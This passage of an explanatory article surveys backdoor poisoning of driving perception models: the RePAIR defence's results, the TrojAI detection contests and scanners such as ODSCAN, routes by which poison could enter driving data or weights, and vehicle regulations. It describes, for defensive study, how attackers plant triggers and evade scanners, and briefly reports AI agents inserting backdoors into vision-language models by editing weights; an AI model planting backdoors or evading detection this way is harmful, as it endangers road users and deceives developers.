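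The example pixel's car score is 1.32 below its road score, because the logarithm of 0.75/0.20 is 1.32. If $m$ is 1, $d$ is 2.32, so the car score rises by 1.16 and the road score falls by 1.16. The probabilities become about 0.69 for car and 0.25 for road. The label is car again, although the original probabilities were 0.80 and 0.15.

Finally, RePAIR restores the model's original label for any pixel outside the selected area that the repair has relabelled as road.

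RePAIR uses a different kind of evidence for SegFormer because no single layer clearly preserves information about the victim class. It compares a pixel with the class averages in several layers and combines the results using a small logistic regression, trained on labels from SegFormer's own output.

### RePAIR on Cityscapes

Brosch and Maag tested RePAIR on eight attacks at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The table gives the remaining ASR for each attack and, in the last row, the average mIoU on ordinary images.

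| Attack | ABL, DeepLabV3+ | Segment Cleanse, DeepLabV3+ | RePAIR, DeepLabV3+ | RePAIR, SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA with NNI | 83.94% | 0.36% | 1.18% | 0.00% |
| IBA with PRL | 94.55% | 0.89% | 1.01% | 0.00% |
| ConSeg | 1.12% | 86.23% | 1.51% | 0.54% |
| OFBA | 0.78% | 0.75% | 1.10% | 0.00% |
| BADSEG, car to road | 17.29% | 3.31% | 2.35% | 0.00% |
| BADSEG, car to person | 90.36% | 94.20% | 1.00% | 0.00% |
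| BADSEG, road to car | 86.19% | 96.85% | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 92.17% | 36.95% | 7.86% | 0.31% |
| Average mIoU | 40.97% | 74.14% | 74.50% | 72.30% |

RePAIR is the only method here that works against every attack. Segment Cleanse does slightly better on IBA and OFBA, but a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect.

RePAIR does not appear to reduce DeepLabV3+'s mIoU, which at 74.50 per cent is a point above that of the undefended models, though still four points below that of a model trained on clean data. SegFormer loses 3.5 points on average. The best protected SegFormer model reached 77.1 per cent on ordinary images, compared with 80.3 per cent for the best undefended one.

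The rate of 0.00 per cent for SegFormer is surprisingly low, since even a clean model makes some of these errors. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, a clean DeepLabV3 model labelled 0.13 per cent of car pixels as road when the trigger was present. The zeros suggest that RePAIR relabels nearly every doubtful road pixel as car, including some that really are road. That would also explain part of the loss on ordinary images, but Brosch and Maag don't break the errors down by class.

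The RePAIR paper also doesn't report the share of triggered car pixels that the model labels as car after the repair, which is the number that matters most to a driver. The ASR shows only that the model no longer labels these pixels as road. The other score for triggered images, the poisoned benign accuracy (PBA), excludes victim pixels by definition, so it can't support the paper's claim that RePAIR recovers the attacked classes. The model probably does label most of the car pixels as car again, since the method pushes pixels specifically towards the victim class, and one published example shows this.

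### Where RePAIR is weaker or untested

RePAIR was less effective on PASCAL VOC. On DeepLabV3+, between 5.41 and 19.67 per cent of the victim pixels still took the target label after the repair. The highest figure was for BADSEG, which had started at 92 per cent. Brosch and Maag point out that with the catch-all class "background" as the target, ordinary confusion between a person and the background can look like a backdoor. On SegFormer the figure was again far lower, at most 0.50 per cent. The protected DeepLabV3+ models averaged only 58.21 per cent mIoU on ordinary images, but without an undefended score for comparison, it is unclear how much RePAIR lowered the result.

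The study covers only these two architectures, and each required a different way of reading the internal evidence. Anyone protecting ConvNeXt-T or Swin-T would first have to find out which layers still hold information about the victim class.

RePAIR also searches for only a single pair of classes. Lan and colleagues showed that one trigger can hide cars, people and sidewalks together, and OFBA lets the attacker choose the victim class after training. A defence that restores only the cars would leave the pedestrians missing. Every attack in the trials had one victim class, which for OFBA on Cityscapes was always the car.

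Another weakness of RePAIR is that its image pool must contain triggered images. RePAIR identifies the pair from contradictions between features and output, which a backdoor produces only when its trigger is in the picture. A developer who still has the poisoned training data can use it for the pool. But if the developer bought only the finished model and collected images on ordinary streets, the pool may contain no triggers, and RePAIR couldn't identify the pair. Brosch and Maag don't report how many triggered images their pools contained, or how few would be enough.

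The RePAIR paper also reports no trial on a model without a backdoor. RePAIR should not activate on such a model, but clean models make habitual mistakes too, such as labelling sidewalk as road. If RePAIR treated one of these as an attack, it would start to change correct labels. The worst case would be falsely detecting an attack that makes the model label road as car, because RePAIR would then relabel car pixels as road and could erase real vehicles from the output.

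The running time is also missing. The method searches the reference images for pixels similar to each suspicious one, then reruns part of the network. In a moving vehicle, it would have to do this within a fraction of a second for every frame in which it finds something to repair.

The survey by Abbasi and colleagues recommends testing defences against attackers who know about them, and Brosch and Maag haven't done this either. Their own analysis shows what such an attacker would aim for. They prove that

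$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}} \le \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}\,\big[\eta + (1-\eta)\,\varepsilon\big] + \delta$$

where $\eta$ is the share of attacked pixels that RePAIR fails to select, $\varepsilon$ is the share of selected pixels that keep the false label, and $\delta$ covers victim pixels that take the target label only because of the repair. Suppose the ASR is 95 per cent without a defence, $\varepsilon$ is 1.5 per cent and $\delta$ is zero. If RePAIR misses 1 per cent of the attacked pixels, at most 2.4 per cent of the victim pixels stay mislabelled. If it misses 60 per cent, the limit rises to 58 per cent.

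The defence depends on how much information about the car remains in the network's internal features, and Brosch and Maag publish no measurement of that. The low attack success rates imply that plenty remained in the eight attacks they tested, but none of those attacks tries to remove it. An attacker who controls the training could try to make the internal features of a triggered car resemble those of road too. It is not known whether someone who only supplies poisoned images and labels could do the same.

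## Contests to find backdoored models without knowing the trigger

In all the defence trials, researchers started with a model they knew was backdoored. A company that buys a finished vision model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. The company gets the model file and perhaps a few clean images, and has to decide whether the model is safe to put in a vehicle.

TrojAI is the largest attempt to measure how well anyone can detect backdoored models without knowing the trigger. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020, with NIST as its main evaluator. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 27 collections containing 19,264 trained models, roughly half of which have a backdoor. The collections include image classifiers, malware detectors and language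 models, and several used street scenes.

### How a round worked

In a typical round, the evaluators trained several hundred models and split them into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set with labels showing which models were backdoored, so that teams could develop their detectors on it. They kept the test and holdout sets private.

Each team submitted its detector as a software package, which NIST ran on a machine without internet access. The detector had to estimate the probability that each hidden model was backdoored. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and saw their test score each time, so they could have tuned a detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set was meant to reveal such tuning.

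The first scoring rule was cross-entropy. If $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and $p$ is the detector's answer, the penalty for one model is

$$-\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. The rule penalizes overconfidence severely. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored scores 2.3, and giving it 0.999 scores 6.9, although a buyer would reject the model in both cases. Teams put a lot of effort into moderating their probabilities, so the programme later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), applied here to whole models instead of single images.

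### Invented signs on real roads

The early rounds used traffic-sign classifiers. The evaluators invented signs, pasted them onto road scenes, including some from Cityscapes, and trained models to tell the signs apart. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists 1,008 such classifiers in the public set for Round 4 (February 2021), half of them backdoored.

The trigger was either a small coloured polygon or an Instagram-style colour filter over the whole image. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the sign or in one colour. The evaluators taught a model these conditions by also training it on correctly labelled images with the polygon on the wrong sign. A buyer who tried the right polygon on the wrong sign would therefore have seen nothing unusual.

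Round 13 (February 2023) moved to object detectors. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* lists 128 models for training, 192 for testing and 192 for the holdout set, but Reese and colleagues count 121, 185 and 180. Some models learned to detect invented signs on scenes from Cityscapes or the video game GTA5, and others learned from aerial photographs. The architectures were SSD, Faster R-CNN and the transformer DETR.

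The triggers in this round could change an object's class, delete its box, shift the box horizontally or vertically by its own size, or add a box around the trigger. The deleted and added boxes resemble the vanished and invented objects in segmentation, except that the objects here were mostly signs rather than cars. The training data for some clean models also included harmless triggers as decoys. Each model came with 20 clean images, and a detector had ten minutes to classify the model as clean or backdoored.

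### Reconstructing the trigger

One of the two main approaches, trigger inversion, is the one that Segment Cleanse uses: the scanner tries to reconstruct a small trigger for each possible target class. In a common form of the search for classifiers, $x_i$ are the clean images, $t$ is the target class, $\Delta$ is the pattern of a patch and $m$ is a mask that sets where the patch covers the image:

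$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the model labels the patched images $t$, and the second keeps the patch small. A scanner that finds a suspiciously small patch can also show it to the buyer as evidence.

Search time grows quickly with the number of classes, because a trigger may work for only one victim class and one target class. Twenty classes give 380 ordered pairs. Purdue University's K-Arm method saves time by running a few steps of the search on one candidate at a time and returning mostly to those whose patch is shrinking fastest. According to Reese and colleagues, the method cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier scanners.

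### Reading the weights

The other main approach, weight analysis, looks for traces that backdoor training leaves in the model's weights, so it doesn't need to run the model on any images.

A team at the University of California San Diego found one trace of a backdoor in classifiers where a trigger sends every class to the same target. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class. The target class's row has to respond to the features of every kind of object when the trigger is present, so it tends to have an unusually large sum. A standard outlier test can identify that row.

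Most weight detectors are less specific. They reduce each model to a list of numbers, such as the largest weight in each layer, and train a second, much smaller classifier on the public models to separate clean from backdoored ones. This is fast, but it requires many example models already labeled as clean or backdoored, which a buyer of a single driving model is unlikely to have. A high score also doesn't give the buyer a trigger to test.

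### Which approach did better

The table gives the best AUC that the final report lists for each approach. It includes Round 10, which used COCO images, for comparison.

| Round | Task | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | Invented signs | 100 | 0.91 | not listed |
| 2, August 2020 | Invented signs | 144 | 0.91 | not listed |
| 3, December 2020 | Invented signs | 288 | 0.92 | not listed |
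| 4, February 2021 | Invented signs | 288 | 0.93 | not listed |
| 10, August 2022 | Object detection, COCO | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, September 2022 | Invented signs | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 13, February 2023 | Object detection, mixed images | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. The driving-related rounds only partly support this, because weight analysis was clearly ahead in Round 11. It is unclear whether weight analysis's score of 0.99 in that round comes from the hidden models.

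That result may also depend on many of the later models having started from the same public, pretrained networks. The detector subtracted a reference model's weights before looking for differences, but an attacker could reorder a network's neurons without changing its output, and the weights would no longer line up with the reference. When the researchers sorted the weights so that order didn't matter, the AUC in Round 11 fell from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNet models and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers. Another table in the same report gives 0.99 for the sorted version over the whole round, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

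In Round 13, the best weight detector reached only 0.75, and seven versions of the one that had done well in Round 11 scored between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. One possible reason is the models' spare capacity. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told participants that these models had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, and a network with many unneeded parameters has more room to hide a backdoor. But the round also mixed road scenes with aerial images, added an architecture and supplied only 121 training examples, so any of these could be the cause.

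### ODSCAN

ODSCAN won Round 13 with an AUC of 0.926, compared with about 0.76 for the runner-up. ODSCAN is a trigger-inversion scanner for object detectors that Purdue researchers published in 2024.

Object detectors are hard to scan for backdoors because they propose many boxes per image, and a trigger might affect any of them. Existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours per model, 300 times the contest's time limit. ODSCAN first uses the clean images to choose a few promising pairs of victim and target class. For each pair, it places a patch near a victim object and briefly tries to flip all the boxes to the target class. It then drops the boxes that hardly respond and concentrates on the rest. This cuts the time to a few hundred seconds per model.

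ODSCAN's final step is to decide whether the patch it has found is really a trigger. A well-chosen patch can exploit weaknesses even in a clean detector more than half the time, while an imperfect reconstruction of a real trigger often succeeds only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Because these success rates overlap, ODSCAN also considers the model's confidence in the flipped boxes.

ODSCAN correctly classified 94 per cent of 594 models from Rounds 10 and 13 as clean or backdoored, compared with 61 per cent for scanners adapted from image classification. Of the 594 models, 304 were clean.

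Later tests by other researchers were much less favourable. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested ODSCAN on 360 models in 18 settings, including attacks that create objects, remove them or change their class, and found a mean AUC of 0.58. In a separate test on "scene-level" attacks, ODSCAN's accuracy was exactly 50 per cent in every setting. The paper proposes a rival scanner, which reached 0.87 in the 18 settings. That could bias the comparison, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

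ODSCAN searches only for polygon-shaped triggers, which is sensible in a contest where the patches are polygons. That search would not cover triggers such as a cartoon cat, a motorcycle or a splash of mud.

### Unseen models and false alarms

The main advantage of this design over tests in single papers is its use of hidden models. In single papers, the inventors of a defence usually choose the models. In Round 4, one of the strongest teams submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next detector did worse on the public models but well enough on the hidden ones to beat the target. If the team had been writing an ordinary paper, it might have published one of the first three.

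The evaluators found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set, but success in one round often did not carry over to another. The detectors from two of the three strongest teams in Round 3 did poorly on Round 4, and the third team's did only a little better, although both rounds used invented signs on road scenes.

The clean models matter just as much, because a scanner that flagged every model would catch every backdoor. Reese and colleagues say that false alarms were a major issue throughout TrojAI. A clean model that often confuses two signs can look backdoored. Models can also learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger.

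Purdue's Ex-Ray method tries to filter out such natural triggers. It identifies the internal features that distinguish the two classes on clean images, then checks whether the reconstructed patch changes the same ones. If it does, the patch probably just makes one sign look like the other. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17 to 41 per cent.

A buyer can't work out from an AUC how many good models a scanner would reject. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In the contest, where half the models are backdoored, nine out of ten alarms would be correct. If only one in 1,000 models on the market had a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Nobody knows the real share, but it is surely far below half. The test sets are also too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. With about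 90 clean models, as in Round 13, a scanner that raised no false alarms could still wrongly flag around 3 per cent of clean models in the long run.

### Easier and harder than a real purchase

The contest was easier than practice partly because the teams knew what kinds of trigger to expect and had labelled examples of them. The invented signs and flat polygons were also much simpler than real street scenes. In Round 11, detectors were more than 20 percentage points less accurate on backdoored models that had no colour-filter trigger. Small local patches, which are closer to a sticker on a car, were harder to detect than colour filters.

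The attackers in the contest didn't try to evade any particular scanner. A team from Indiana University, itself part of TrojAI, showed that an attack can be designed to do so. Its attack, GRASP, changes how a model responds to images close to the triggered ones, so that a gradient-guided search no longer finds the trigger.

In other respects, the contest was harder than a car maker's own checks would be. A car maker could spend days rather than ten minutes on a model, and its engineers could look at suspicious patches themselves, which the automated tests didn't allow. But the car maker would need access to the model's internals. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) points out that ODSCAN requires both full access to the model and training data. A supplier that delivers a sealed camera unit may provide neither. The paper also describes backdoor defences for object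 detectors as still in their infancy.

The Round 13 test set was hidden during the original contest but has been available since September 2025 as part of NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, so a new scanner's score on it is weaker evidence than a score from that contest.

### No round for segmentation

Although Cityscapes supplied backgrounds for the signs, none of TrojAI's 27 collections contains segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. The AUCs above therefore can't be carried over to such models. Segment Cleanse scans segmentation models, but it has not been tested on a comparable set of hidden ones. Reese and colleagues also warn that another technique, which looks for image regions with an unusually strong influence on the output, may not work for segmentation because triggers there don't usually stand out in this way.

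A segmentation round would be feasible but would take a lot of computing time. The simpler TrojAI classifiers each took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 400 models would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours on one A100, and segmentation models would probably take longer. The evaluators could put backdoors such as IBA, ConSeg and BADSEG in half of the models and keep at least one kind of trigger out of the public set. Scores on that trigger would show whether a scanner can find a backdoor its developers did not expect.

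## Where poison could enter the supply of driving data, and what rules require

The researchers in these experiments had free access to the data and models they attacked. To plant a backdoor in a commercial driving system, an attacker would have to gain access to its training images, labels or weights, then get the changes past the developer's checks.

| Route | Who could tamper | What they could change |
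|---|---|---|
| Copy of a public dataset | Whoever hosts or repackages the copy | Images and labels |
| Outside annotation firm | An annotator, a supervisor or an intruder | Labels, and sometimes images |
| Footage from drivers or a fleet | A contributor | Images |
| Synthetic images | The publisher of the image generator | Images, which then carry the wrong labels |
| Downloaded weights | The publisher, or an intruder on the download site | The model itself |

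### Copies of Cityscapes

The official Cityscapes site gives the data only to registered users. Its *Terms and Conditions* require users to show a scientific interest and forbid them to pass the data on. An attacker would need insider access to the servers, or would have to break into them, to alter the official files.

Unofficial copies of Cityscapes exist despite the ban. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents lists one, with the main images in an 11.59 GB archive and the fine labels in a separate 253 MB archive. Anyone who trains on this copy has to trust the stranger who uploaded it, though the listing is not evidence of tampering.

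The standard check is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so a developer can detect tampering by comparing the hash of a download with one that the dataset's makers have published. The comparison has to include the labels, because an attack that changes only labels, like the one with the umbrella, would leave the image archive and its hash unchanged. File-sharing software also checks hashes, but the uploader supplies those, so they show only that the download matches the uploader's version.

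Developers can't assume that their software makes this comparison. Gemfury hosts a copy of the Cityscapes loader for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and the step in that copy that unpacks the archives checks only that the files exist.

A hash also can't reveal poison that was already in the data when the makers calculated the hash. Cityscapes comes with no guarantee against this. Its terms include a warning that the dataset may contain errors, and they exclude liability for its correctness.

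### Would a poisoned Cityscapes reach a car?

The main objection is that poison in Cityscapes is unlikely to reach a commercial vehicle. The dataset has only 2,975 finely labelled training images, and a driving company can collect far more with its own cars. The licence also allows only non-commercial use, such as research, teaching and publications. Users may share models trained on the data, but the ban on commercial use covers "any derivative work", including those models.

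The Cityscapes licence is open to "non-academic entities", so a carmaker's research team could train on the dataset for a publication. Daimler is also one of the three rights holders, and the licence restricts users rather than owners. The terms don't show whether Daimler has ever used the dataset for a product.

The usual reply to the objection is that companies reuse research weights and methods, and label their own images much as researchers do. Reusing weights could carry a backdoor from a research model into a product, but reusing an architecture or a training method couldn't, because poisoned data leaves the backdoor in the weights. If companies label images in a similar way, an attacker could poison the companies' data without tampering with Cityscapes.

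The last point has the best support. The same kind of attack worked on both Cityscapes and BDD100K, so the weakness evidently isn't specific to one dataset. The evidence for reused weights is much weaker. The licence allows researchers to share models trained on Cityscapes, but that isn't evidence that any company has put one in a vehicle. Cityscapes is therefore better seen as a test case for what could happen to a company's own data than as a likely source of the poison.

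### Annotators and their supervisors

A single annotator could falsify enough labels to poison a small dataset. The PRL version of IBA needed 30 to 149 altered images on Cityscapes. At an hour and a half per label map, that is about one to six weeks of full-time work. But an annotator who can edit only labels couldn't paste IBA's trigger picture into the images and would have to use a trigger that is already there.

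A larger dataset makes this harder for one person. Five per cent of 100,000 label maps is 5,000 maps, or nearly four years of work at the same rate. A supervisor, or an intruder with access to the finished files, could avoid this limit by changing many label maps at once.

Random review works well against all of them if the poisoning rate is high enough. If 1 per cent of the label maps are false, a reviewer who opens 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the chance is 26 per cent. A reviewer who opens a false map could still overlook the false label if it is on a car only a few pixels wide.

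A company can also send some images to a second annotation firm and compare the labels. This would expose deliberate changes unless both firms were dishonest. The comparison should count disagreements separately for each pair of classes, so that a repeated false label stands out from ordinary errors.

A provenance record helps after someone has found a false label. It lists where each image came from, who labelled it, who approved it and when anyone changed it. If the record shows that one annotator made the false label, the company can recheck that person's other work instead of the whole dataset. The record has to be kept where the annotation firm can't change it, or an intruder at the firm could rewrite it.

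### Footage from drivers

Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded the videos in BDD100K, so an attacker could easily have joined them. But without an annotator's help, a contributor is limited to a clean-label attack, which typically needs more poisoned samples.

Sampling makes poisoning even harder, because only about 7 per cent of the BDD100K videos supplied a training image with pixel labels. A contributor would have had to supply about 5,000 of the 100,000 videos to account for 350 images, or 5 per cent, of that training set. At 40 seconds each, those videos would total about 56 hours, so the work isn't prohibitive. Limiting the number of videos from each driver would prevent one account from supplying that many, but an attacker could open more accounts.

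An attacker could also put an object beside a road that a company's cars use. This would probably backfire, because the cars would record the object, honest annotators would label the scene correctly, and the model would learn to ignore it.

Automatic labelling could remove that protection. Suppose a company uses its current model to draft labels for new footage, and the model already has a backdoor. When the trigger appears, the model labels the car "road". If nobody corrects the label, it enters the next training set with the trigger, and the new model may learn the same backdoor. The company could reduce this risk by drafting labels with two models trained on different data and having a person review every disagreement.

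### Synthetic images

Developers sometimes add computer-generated images to their training data, for instance to get more examples of rare signs. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the image generator has a backdoor. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a generator on a model-sharing site and never has contact with the victim's data.

The generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Most of its pictures are normal, but when the user asks for one particular sign, it sometimes returns a different sign with a magenta square on it. The user then unknowingly mislabels this picture as the sign they asked for.

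Aiken and colleagues trained classifiers on such pictures of German and North American signs. In the two attacks that produced false labels, 54 to 100 per cent of the test signs with a magenta square set off the backdoor, compared with less than 4 per cent for classifiers trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. A third attack put the square on the correct sign, so every label was right. It was less effective, with 18 to 64 per cent of test signs with the square setting off the backdoor.

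A backdoor may need very few poisoned pictures. In the test with a 100 per cent success rate, the generator added the square to 2.7 per cent of its pictures of the victim sign, or about 27 of the 40,000 pictures in the training set. But a faster way of running the same generator raised the share to 3.9 per cent and cut the success rate to 54 per cent, so success must depend on more than the number of poisoned pictures.

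The attack's designers had tried to make the classifier confuse one chosen sign with another, but the square also affected other signs. They conclude that the method isn't yet suitable for attacks on a single class.

A developer could look for this backdoor by inspecting the generated pictures. The magenta squares are easy to see, but Aiken and colleagues chose them to make counting easier and expect that an attacker could use something subtler. They also tried a defence that reconstructs the generator's trigger. On the traffic signs, it succeeded in at least 11 of 15 attempts per setting, but they counted an attempt as a success if the reconstructed trigger simply produced more marked pictures than normal.

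Aiken and colleagues think the defence is too demanding, because the defender must repeat it for every class and generate 512 pictures each time. For the 43 German signs, one attempt per class would take about 22,000 pictures. The researchers generated 43,000 to train one classifier, so generating 22,000 is hardly an obstacle, though looking through them all might be.

They didn't test segmentation. A generator of segmentation training data would have to supply a label map with each street scene or create a scene to fit an existing map, and each method would give an attacker different ways to cause a mismatch between the image and its labels.

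### Downloaded weights

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. Reese and colleagues point out that a buyer or user of such a model can often see little or none of the original training data. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet every outside dataset and model it relies on.

A developer who downloads backdoored weights may never receive the poisoned data, and there may be none. Abbasi and colleagues describe attackers who alter the weights in a finished model file, which can leave no clear trace in the training data. Some of these changes survive fine-tuning or compression.

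Checking data is not enough, because backdoors may not come from data at all. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *TrojanMaxxing* that AI agents could put backdoors into vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by changing the models' weights directly, without any training.

A hash or digital signature confirms that a model file is the one its publisher released. This protects against an intruder on the download site, but not against a backdoor that the publisher added deliberately or introduced unknowingly by training on poisoned data. A few attacks bypass file checks. Abbasi and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a single bit in the memory of a running device was enough to plant or activate a backdoor, though the attacker would need a way to interfere with the device.

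Model scanners could in principle catch what hashes miss, but their results on unfamiliar models are too uneven to rely on. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing and provenance checks with filters and monitoring while the system is in use.

### Has it happened on the road?

None of the attack studies described above documents a backdoor in a commercial driving system. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiments can't show whether anyone has attacked a carmaker this way, or how often. Reese and colleagues call the threat real, but the example in their summary, a poisoned system for detecting network intruders, is hypothetical.

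If public incident databases contained no backdoor cases, that would be weak evidence that driving models have no backdoors. A backdoor causes no incident until someone triggers it, and a crash it caused would look much like an ordinary perception failure, because all models sometimes miss a car.

To tell the two apart, investigators would need the exact version of the model and the camera images from before the crash. They could edit suspicious objects out of the images and run the model again. If removing a certain sticker made the model detect the car it had missed, and a separately trained model detected the car in both the original and edited images, they would have strong reason to suspect a backdoor. To confirm it, they would also want to find the poisoned training images, since a sticker can confuse a model that has no backdoor.

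### UN Regulation 155

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It applies to cars, vans, lorries and most other road vehicles with at least one electronic control unit. In countries that apply the regulation, an authority must refuse to approve a new vehicle type if the manufacturer hasn't met the regulation's requirements. The manufacturer also needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system.

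The regulation includes a long list of threats that every manufacturer must consider. The list never mentions training data or machine learning. It does mention backdoors, but means hidden ways into a server. Several entries come close to the problem:

- staff who abuse their access to the servers that support vehicles on the road
- software that someone has altered before an otherwise secure update
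- hardware or software that a supplier has designed to enable an attack
- manipulation of what a sensor records, with a magnet near a gearbox sensor as the example

A poisoned vision model could fit the second or third entry, and a sticker placed in front of a camera somewhat resembles the fourth. But against compromised supplies, the regulation requires only good cybersecurity practice in development. Against altered updates, it requires a secure update procedure, which would deliver a backdoored model just as it would a clean one.

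The general duties go further than the threat list. A manufacturer must identify and manage risks from its suppliers, and its risk assessment must cover "any other relevant risk". After a decade of published research on backdoors, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that poisoned training data is irrelevant to a car that steers by camera. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, participants in a UN workshop on the regulation concluded that the risk assessment mattered most and that the threat list shouldn't become a checklist.

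How much this achieves depends on the approval authority. Its staff must check the manufacturer's documents and test a sample of the security measures on a vehicle. If the manufacturer's assessment leaves out training data, nothing in the threat list would prompt them to ask about it. If they did ask, a vehicle test without the trigger would not reveal a backdoor, so they would have to examine how the manufacturer obtained and checked its data.

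Manufacturers must also keep data that would allow attacks to be investigated, and report on new attacks at least once a year. UNECE requires them to send these reports to the authority, not the public, which is another reason public records could be incomplete.

This version of the regulation includes amendments in force since January 2025. It isn't on the Council of the EU's list of regulations up for amendment in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some changes were still under informal review in May 2026, but they concerned matters such as converted vehicles and household equipment plugged into vehicles.

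The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement that the United States, Canada and China haven't joined, so it doesn't govern approvals there. Robotaxis have spread fastest in the United States and China. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, cites an estimate of 8,000 vehicles in the two countries' private fleets by the end of 2025.

### The new UN rules for driverless vehicles

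On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. It passed the same requirements twice, as UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement and as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. The rules don't cover assisted driving, in which a person remains responsible.

Reports disagree about when the new global rules for driverless vehicles take effect. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirates news agency WAM, gives a date about a month after adoption, but a UN official told AFP he expected January 2027. January is more plausible for the regulation under the 1958 agreement, because member countries have six months to object to a new regulation. On that timetable, it is not yet in force in December 2026.

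The rules require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these documents and on monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests.

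For backdoors, an audit is better than a fixed driving test, which a poisoned model would pass. An auditor can ask where the training labels came from, who reviewed them and whether anyone could have changed them afterwards. But this works only if the auditor thinks to ask. The published summaries of the rules mention audits, test tools and data recorders, but not poisoned training data.

More specific guidance may follow. A UN working group's draft reference document on AI in vehicles, dated April 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes data management among five stages at which risks can arise, but it is not a rule. The group responsible for the driverless-vehicle rules also plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

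### The EU AI Act, ISO/PAS 8800 and NIST

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and against tampering with pretrained components. But Article 2 exempts products covered by certain existing EU safety laws, including the approval law for cars, from most of the Act. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Article 15 therefore doesn't directly oblige a carmaker to check its training data for poison.

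ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers how developers should specify, check and maintain their datasets. Following it would produce many of the records needed to trace a false label, but it mainly addresses errors and technical shortcomings rather than deliberate attacks, and it is voluntary. Regulation 155 gives three older ISO standards as examples of what approval staff should know, including ISO/SAE 21434 on vehicle cybersecurity, but does not mention ISO/PAS 8800.

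Of all these documents, NIST's 2025 guidance on adversarial machine learning describes backdoor poisoning in the most detail, but it is voluntary and not specific to vehicles. For large datasets gathered from the web, it recommends that providers publish cryptographic hashes and that users compare their downloads with them before training. This check would suit copies of Cityscapes just as well.
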